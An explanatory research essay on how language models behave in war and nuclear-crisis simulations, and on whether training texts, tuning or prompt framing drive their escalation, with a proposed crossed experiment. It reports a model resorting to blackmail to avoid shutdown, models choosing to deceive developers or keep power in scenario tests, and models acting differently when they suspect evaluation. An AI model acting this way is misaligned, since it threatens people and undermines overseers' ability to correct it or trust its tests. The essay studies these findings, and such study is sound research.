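The models responded least to military strength. Hua and colleagues cut Germany's standing army from 890,000 soldiers to 300,000 and raised France's from 910,000 to 2.7 million. On average, the weakened Germany still entered the war in the fourth round, although individual runs ranged from the second to the seventh. Population and wealth had no obvious effect either. Realists of every kind hold that relative power matters, and a player working out its chances of winning would also consider it. The models responded instead to descriptions of grievances, moods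 and ambitions. With so few runs, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed, but these results suggest that GPT-4's choices depended more on how the countries' characters were described than on either realist theory or the exact history.

The American result is harder to interpret. The new line in the profile mentioned patriotic fervour and growing military power but no preferred side. Yet the United States approached Britain and France for alliances in all three runs, and it never approached Germany in the printed examples. The model may have drawn on the other countries' profiles, in which Germany appeared as the ambitious power, or on knowledge of which side America eventually joined.

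Hua and colleagues took the mobilisation on a sunny day as a sign that a conflict like the First World War was bound to occur eventually, but none of those three runs reached war. A simulation cannot show that the real war was inevitable when its countries start with the resentments of 1914 and are instructed to look for enemies.

#### Teaching a model that the war never happened

In another part of the same study, Hua and colleagues came closer than anyone else has to changing what a model learned and then rerunning a war simulation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 108 short conversations in which Austria-Hungary did not declare war after the assassination and the First World War did not happen. They reasoned that if the model relied on its memory of the war, at least some runs should now end peacefully. All seven still ended in a global war, and they concluded that the simulation may not depend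 on the training data.

That conclusion doesn't follow. GPT-3.5 was a poor choice for the test because its disguised wars had matched the historical record only 8 per cent of the time, so it had little historical recall to lose. The 108 conversations also named Austria-Hungary and Serbia, while the simulation was about Country A and Country S, so if the disguise worked as intended, false facts about the named countries would have had no effect. The conversations also altered only one event and left intact everything else the model had learned about rival states, alliances and wars. The result is evidence against the narrow claim that GPT-3.5 fought because it remembered this war, but it is almost no evidence about the influence of realist theory.

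### Why hiding the names may not be enough

A historically informed reader would probably recognise 1914 in WarAgent's anonymised scenario. The countries keep their real initials, and assassins from Country S kill Country A's king. Country B is a small island with large colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined. A language model trained on thousands of accounts of 1914 could make the same inference without stating it. It may also recognise the pattern only partly, enough to make some moves more likely without reproducing the whole sequence.

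Even perfectly disguising a historical crisis would only prevent a model from replaying the events in its training data. An assassination followed by an ultimatum is a familiar plot under any names, and the model could escalate because stories that begin this way usually escalate.

Another approach is to tell a model to forget later events. The prompts in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) instruct a model to answer as though its memory ended on the last day of a chosen year and it never learned what happened afterward. This may change what the model writes, but everything it learned is still in its parameters. For example, a model told that its memory ends in 1913 could avoid mentioning the First World War but still predict a war because of what it learned about 1914.

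### What fine-tuning adds

Changing a model's training tests for this confound more directly than changing its prompt. No published study appears to have rerun a crisis simulation after adding realist theory, other strategic writing or texts that promote peace to a model's training data, or after removing them. Related evidence comes from models at different stages of training and from experiments on other kinds of text.

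In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base launched far more nuclear strikes than the fine-tuned GPT-4. This gap does not measure how much fine-tuning restrained the model, because fine-tuning changes several things together. It teaches a model to treat a prompt as a request instead of a page to continue, to keep to a list of options, and to prefer the kinds of answer that human raters like. Only the last of these bears on how warlike a model is.

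Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that it did not target. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to express nineteenth-century opinions on other subjects, such as the place of women. Raters who reward polite answers to everyday questions could likewise change how a model conducts a blockade in a simulation, even if they never rated a response about blockades.

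#### Payne's threshold

Payne suggests that training on human feedback explains why GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games and escalated under deadlines. Human raters reward answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. Payne hypothesizes that a model trained this way comes to value de-escalation for its own sake, even where it leads to defeat. On this account, the training sets a high threshold for escalation rather than an outright ban, and enough pressure can overcome it. GPT-5.2's median peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines.

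Payne also finds traces of the training in how GPT-5.2 escalated. It described its strikes as strictly limited to military targets and away from population centres, and it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to launch against the enemy's cities.

Payne admits that outsiders cannot test this directly, because OpenAI has not published the details of its training and the difference could come from elsewhere, such as the design of the underlying model. Anthropic and Google also use human feedback, yet Claude made strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent of its games, against 36 per cent for GPT-5.2. Human feedback in general therefore cannot be the cause, and the hypothesis has to be about the particular preferences that OpenAI rewarded. Stopping short of all-out war also does not need a moral explanation, because a player wins by taking territory and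 a lower step was often enough for that.

If Payne is right, studies of training texts also have to account for tuning. The corpus could teach a model the arguments for escalation, while tuning determines how desperate its position must be before it acts on them. Two models trained on the same realist books but tuned differently would then behave alike only under extreme pressure.

#### Situations the tuning never covered

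Anthropic gave a different account of how a harmful tendency can survive fine-tuning. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*, models resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of scenarios that threatened their goals or existence. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it believed the source was internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. Its fine-tuning had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, without examples of a model using tools, and had failed to discourage the behaviour.

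On this account, the tuning set no threshold in such situations because it had hardly covered them. Leading a nuclear power is just as remote from ordinary chat, so habits from the corpus might pass into a crisis simulation unchanged. Training on examples of good behaviour had only a small effect on the blackmail. Anthropic had more success when it rewrote the examples to give admirable reasons for acting safely, and when it added conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. Anthropic can inspect its own training data, so its diagnosis is more credible than an outsider's guess, but it stated the link to internet text as a belief. Testing that link in a controlled experiment would require varying the training texts.

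### Varying what a model learns about AI

For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI or villainous machines, about 9 per cent of the total. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems facing serious decisions, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

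The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action was the one that would help an AI keep its power, deceive its developers or avoid shutdown. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Questions matched to the invented documents | Other questions |
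|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Texts about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to topics the invented documents had not covered. Removing the texts about AI helped less. Adding bad examples raised the rate by six points on the matched questions but did not raise it on the others.

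A model choosing at random would score 50 per cent, because there were two options and the researchers tried both orders. The models trained on ordinary text and on bad examples therefore had almost no preference. The experiment clearly shows that texts can teach good conduct and that removing texts about AI shifts choices. The evidence that stories about bad AI teach bad conduct is much weaker.

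The effects also persisted after fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models in the same way, including on about 150,000 safety examples, and then instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the matched questions, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. This is a cleaner comparison than GPT-4 against GPT-4-Base because the researchers varied only the models' earlier training data. But they trained each version only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

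The texts in the experiment described AI systems, and the researchers then told the model that it was one. A nation agent is told that it is a state, and realist texts describe states, so they could affect it in the same way. But states appear in many more kinds of writing than AI assistants do, and 1 per cent of a corpus is a very large amount of text on one theme. The model in the experiment also made single decisions without an opponent. If the pattern held for realism, it would support Panda and Reddie's call for more writing on restraint, because adding examples of good conduct had a larger effect than removing bad ones.

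The effect also appeared when the texts were added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1 per cent of the first stage of training, the fine-tuned model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent when the examples were present throughout. A full training run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI processor. Adding texts near the end takes far less computing, so it is realistic to train an existing open model further on Waltz and Kahn.

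Removing an influence could be harder, because the texts that carry it may not look like theory. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that fiction and role-play could make a small model misaligned even though the training data passed a safety screen. Similarly, a filter that deleted all realist scholarship would leave war novels and spy thrillers in the training data.

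### Models that stop at a date

Several groups have trained models only on old text, which excludes all later theory. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98 per cent of the tokens came from books in Harvard's library. Such a model cannot have learned from Schelling, Kahn, Jervis or Waltz, and it cannot recall how the July 1914 crisis ended. It would suit WarAgent's first scenario, but nobody appears to have run a crisis simulation with it or with any similar model.

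Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is difficult. Scanned books carry modern library stamps and catalogue notes, and an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Talkie-1930, a larger model with a cutoff in 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge, because developers usually use a modern model to write or grade the examples. To limit this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

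They tested the cutoff with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025, by measuring how much each event surprised the model. If a model assigns probability *P* to a description that is *n* bytes long, its surprise is

−log₂(*P*) / *n*

so an event that the model finds less likely scores higher. Models trained on old text became more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B stayed about equally surprised throughout. The same measure would suit WarAgent's disguise. A model that found the real course of events much less surprising than an equally plausible invented one would probably have recognised the war.

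Even with a perfectly clean cutoff, the training data would still contain realist ideas. David Hume published an essay on the balance of power in 1752, English readers could buy several translations of Thucydides before 1913, and many books on Napoleon appeared in the nineteenth century. If TypewriterLM armed and formed alliances against a rising state, its behavior could still come from this older tradition, though not from twentieth-century theorists.

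Models trained only on old text are also weak. On hard multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM answered 27.9 per cent correctly, barely above guessing among four options, while the modern Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, scored 51.6 per cent. Some of that gap exists because the questions cover science that nobody knew in 1913. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 for about 1,440 dollars. It reproduced the style of the period far better than a modern model did, but its continuations made less sense than GPT-4o's. In a simulation, a model that struggles to follow an argument for a paragraph could choose peace or war almost at random.

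## An experiment that could separate the explanations

Training a new model on old books is an expensive way to control what it has learned, and the resulting models are too weak to simulate a crisis. A cheaper experiment, which neither Rivera and colleagues nor Payne ran, would take one capable model and vary the incentives independently of how the players are described.

### Two games and two descriptions

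Suppose two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to attack or hold back. Every version of the prompt gives the payoffs in points and the same goal of scoring as many points as possible. Each version uses either a security dilemma, with payoffs ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or a harmless game in which holding back always scores more points than attacking.

| Outcome, from one player's side | Security dilemma | Harmless game |
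|---|---|---|
| Attack while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both attack | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back while the other attacks | 1 | 2 |

In the security dilemma, attacking earns one point more than holding back, whatever the other player does, while in the harmless game holding back earns one point more. Both games use the same four numbers, so the prompts look almost identical. Because there is only one round, a description that changes what the model expects of its rival cannot change the best move, though it could in a Stag Hunt.

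Each game has two descriptions. One presents the players as nuclear-armed states in a crisis, with the moves "attack" and "hold back". The other calls the players X and Y and the moves J and K. The experimenter should also vary which move comes first and which letter stands for attacking, because the order of the options alone changed some choices in Robinson and Burden's stories.

Crossing the games with the descriptions produces four versions. The attack rates below are invented to show how to read the result.

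| Invented attack rates | Nuclear states | Neutral letters |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | 80% | 60% |
| Harmless game | 30% | 10% |

Changing the payoffs from the dilemma to the harmless game lowers the attack rate by 50 percentage points under either description, which is the incentive effect. Changing the description from nuclear states to letters lowers it by 20 percentage points in either game, which is the label effect. This model would be responding mainly to the payoffs, but the nuclear setting would make it attack more often even where attacking lowers its score.

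A researcher who compared only a nuclear crisis with dangerous payoffs and an abstract game with safe ones would see the rate fall from 80 to 10 per cent, but could not tell how much of the fall came from the setting and how much from the payoffs. Most crisis simulations provide even less evidence, because they contain only the version in the top left of the table.

### When the effects do not add up

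The model might instead produce these rates, which are also invented.

| Invented attack rates | Nuclear states | Neutral letters |
|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | 90% | 40% |
| Harmless game | 10% | 10% |

Changing only the payoffs of the harmless game with letters raises the attack rate by 30 points, and changing only its description does not raise the rate. Changing both raises it by 80 points, so 50 of those points appear only when the dangerous payoffs and the nuclear description are combined, which statisticians call an interaction.

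The 80 points cannot be divided between the payoffs and the description in a single correct way, because the description has an effect only once the payoffs have changed. If the experimenter changes the payoffs first, they account for 30 points and the description for the other 50. If the experimenter changes the description first, it accounts for none of the points and the payoffs account for all 80.

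Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the first table, the label adds 20 percentage points to the attack rate in both games, but it multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.7 in the dilemma and by 3.9 in the harmless game. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

### Comparing the model with the best move

League and Dawson suggest comparing models' decisions with mathematically optimal behaviour. The benchmark could be an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, or the best policy that a reinforcement-learning program can find. They credit Jon Wetzel and colleagues with starting the second kind of comparison. The optimum is easy to calculate in the two games above, since a player who wants points should always attack in the dilemma and never in the harmless game, however the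 game is described.

In the first invented table, the model playing a nuclear state attacks 20 points too rarely in the dilemma and 30 points too often in the harmless game. When letters replace the nuclear description, it attacks 40 points too rarely in the dilemma and 10 points too often in the harmless game. The nuclear label therefore makes the model attack 20 points more often in both games, but the average error is 25 points under either description.

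In the second table, the average error is 10 points for nuclear states and 35 for letters. The military story improves the model's play, perhaps because it makes the danger in the payoffs easier to notice. That would be evidence against recitation, because a model repeating a learned script about nuclear rivals should also have attacked in the harmless game.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar yardstick, a fixed rule that picks the one action most strongly supported by the structure of each of 144 two-player games. Such a yardstick can also reveal a bias towards peace. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) paired models with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution to a shared fund a loss. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so.

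Optimal play measures how well a model calculates, not how good its judgement is. In Touchent's nuclear game, where launching always guaranteed victory, GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when its side was losing. Opus therefore gave up a certain win when the sides were level, but many governments would prefer its advice.

### How many games the test needs

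With the invented rates, the hardest difference to detect is the one between 80 and 60 per cent. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *m* is their average, the number of games needed in each cell of the table is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

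The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is just over 81, so the test needs about 82 games per cell, or 328 for the whole table.

Touchent's test of prompt and reasoning languages also used a crossed design, with 30 games per cell. That was enough to detect the large effect of the reasoning language, but not enough to distinguish the 13-point effect of the prompt language from chance. With 30 games per cell, a researcher would detect a real difference between 80 and 60 per cent only about four times in ten.

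Detecting an interaction usually takes more games. If the nuclear label added 20 points in the dilemma and nothing in the harmless game, showing that its effect differed between the two would take about 160 games per cell. That is still feasible. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) ran 10,000 games, crossing five models, ten payoff scales, five languages and four pairings of personas, with ten repetitions of each combination.

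#### Why more runs do not remove a bias

A measured attack rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 points either way after 82 games, and less than 1 point after 8,200. But all those games test the same model, with whatever tendencies its training gave it. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight. Detecting such a bias requires comparing the model with something outside it, such as calculated optimal play, human players or other models.

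Support for a claim about language models in general therefore depends more on the number of models than on the number of games. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgements about whether to start a war, but calculated the uncertainty of the averages using a sample size of 20, the number of models.

The prompt's wording can also introduce bias, and repeating the runs will not remove it. A single paragraph about nuclear states may contain an unusually alarming phrase, so the experimenter should write several versions of each description. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) gives an example in which the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table appears with standard, moralised and risk-focused instructions.

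### Changing what the model has learned

Changing the payoffs and the description does not change the training corpus. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their nuclear benchmark, where the advice varied with the state but the design could not show whether training data or later training caused the variation.

A third factor, the text used for further training, would fill this gap. The researcher would continue training three copies of one open model, which anyone can download and modify, on texts of equal length. One copy would learn from realist theory and nuclear strategy, and another from writing about cooperation, restraint and negotiated ways out of crises. The third would learn from texts in the same style that had nothing to do with states.

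In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show that a similar design can work. They generated four sets of documents about people who use AI chatbots, all based on the same 1,625 scenarios and roughly matched in length. The sets differed only in the users' main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. They then trained three copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on each set and had the copies play games.

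In one game, a player starts with 10 dollars and sends some to a stranger. The amount triples on the way, and the stranger may return part of it. Copies trained on descriptions of helpful users sent more than copies trained on descriptions of exploitative ones. In a game about sharing a limited resource, one copy trained on the exploitative descriptions led all 15 groups it joined to exhaust the resource. When a copy trained on the helpful descriptions joined instead, 14 of the 15 groups lasted to the end.

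This is good evidence that descriptions in training texts can change strategic behaviour. The documents were much more uniform than real scholarship, though, since each presented the motive it described as an established finding or a background assumption. Realists disagree with one another, so a corpus of their work would probably have a weaker effect.

The experiment needs a copy trained on unrelated texts because further training can change behaviour by itself. Both sets of Qwen copies, including those trained on the exploitative descriptions, sent more money than the original model did to a stranger whose past behaviour was unknown. Comparing the copies only with the original would have suggested that documents about exploitative people make a model more generous.

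Northen and Wang (2026) built a control of this kind in *Teach reality, not ethics*. They trained models on documents about how people and ecosystems depend on each other, and most of the models then made far fewer harmful choices under pressure. Training on a control corpus matched in length, style and reasoning, but without the ecological content, did not produce this improvement. They tested the control only on a smaller model and trained each version once, so the result is only suggestive.

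The texts should also match in how they argue. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of training texts about animal welfare, found that evaluative and moralised passages shifted a model more than concrete descriptions of the same scenarios. Realist theorists often assert what states must do, while much of the literature on peaceful settlements recounts negotiations. If one copy of the model were trained on theory and another on diplomatic history, a difference between them could come from style.

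With three sets of texts, two games, two descriptions and 82 plays per cell, the experiment takes 984 plays. Training each copy three times, as Kumar and colleagues did, raises the total to 2,952. The plays cost little to run, but the comparison between texts would rest on only three training runs for each set.

If realist writing makes models escalate, the copies trained on realist texts should attack more often than those trained on cooperative ones. If they do so even in the harmless game, they are probably reciting the texts. If the gap appears only when the players are nuclear states, the role cue triggers what the copies learned from the texts, and the escalation depends on both causes together. The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, because the added texts might be too few to outweigh what the model had already learned. The researcher should therefore first check that the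 training changed the copies' output about world politics.

### League and Dawson's three studies

League and Dawson propose a research programme of three studies, starting with the cheapest. They would first run one fixed version of one model through a single scenario, varying whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. These were the two main differences between their games and Payne's. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs, which fits the 328 games calculated above. They argue that if the rules and goals cause the escalation, earlier studies measured the set-up of the game and not the models.

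The study would show whether goals or menus matter, but it could not settle the dispute with Panda and Reddie, because a model might pursue a goal it is given either by calculating or by imitating strategic texts. The goals a model sets for itself also come from its training. The study would need the neutral description and the retrained copies to separate these possibilities.

Their study of recitation would come next. It changes a historical scenario in steps, moving it further from the real record. A model that keeps following the record after a change may be reciting, or the historical move may still be the best one. Calculating optimal play would help distinguish these cases too.

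The last and most expensive study would repeat the work on several models to find out whether any pattern holds for language models in general or only for particular ones. League and Dawson prefer models stored on the researchers' own machines, because companies can update hosted models during a study. Using only local models would exclude some of the most advanced ones, which governments may be the most likely to use, so League and Dawson would treat the comparison between local and hosted models as a separate research question.

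### Weak points of the crossed test

The nuclear description differs from the letters in many words, including "nuclear", "state", "crisis" and "attack", so the hypothetical 20-point label effect would not show which of them mattered. "Attack" is a loaded word even when the players are not states, and it may have contributed to the wars in Chupilkin's minimal game. An intermediate version, in which X and Y choose between "attack" and "hold back", would separate the effect of the verb from the effect of playing a state.

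A description can also lead a model to consider harms that the payoff table leaves out. In 13 of the 30 English runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning Touchent's game, its reasoning used words such as "genocide" or "civilians", which were not in the prompt. It launched in one of those 13 runs and in 11 of the other 17. If a model holds back in the dilemma because it counts imagined deaths, it is still weighing consequences, though not the ones in the table.

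#### Games the model already knows

Models can recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma without any story. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-9B in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model played well-known textbook games perfectly. On random payoff tables without names, it came close to an equilibrium in only 34 per cent of games with two moves per player, 18 per cent with three and 2 per cent with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Larger models may do better, but a good score on a famous game is poor evidence that a model calculated its moves.

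The experimenter could draw new payoffs for each game and keep only their ranking, so that the exact numbers never match a textbook, but a model could still recognise the ranking. A model that treated every payoff table as a Prisoner's Dilemma would attack in the harmless game too, so an attack there could come from memorised game theory instead of realism. The version with letters gives an estimate of how often this happens.

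Showing a model the payoffs can also change how it plays. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios, equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken became 7.7 points more common on average across 14 models, and choices that were best for both players together became 10.6 points less common. A test that shows payoffs may therefore make models look more calculating than they would be in a real crisis.

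#### Models that suspect a test

In the 20-model study, Chupilkin told each model that it led a country and asked how willing it was to start a war, from 0 to 100. The prompts covered all 32 combinations of low or high chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell.

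If suspicion lowered all four attack rates in the crossed test equally, the incentive and label effects would remain. But Chupilkin's sentence also changed what the models responded to. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the chance of success had the largest influence on only eight, and civilian deaths on the other 12. Suspicion of a test might therefore make a model appear less responsive to incentives than it really is. But the sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so it may have worked partly as a request to be humane.

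Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, even when no one has told them. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, and criticises the company for not reporting the direction or size of the effect.

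Suspecting a test could shift a model's behaviour in either direction. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent of those in which it did not. But in one run a model reasoned that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour a chemical mixture, and poured it. A model in a wargame could likewise guess that the researchers were checking for restraint, or that they wanted to see it play to win.

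A researcher could add Chupilkin's sentence to half the games to measure how much an open announcement changes the results. Making the test look more like ordinary use might also make the model less suspicious. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed much less awareness of being tested in simulated everyday use than in traditional evaluations. This realism conflicts with the crossed design, because a table of points is an obvious sign of an experiment, while a realistic request for advice in a crisis would leave the model to guess the payoffs.
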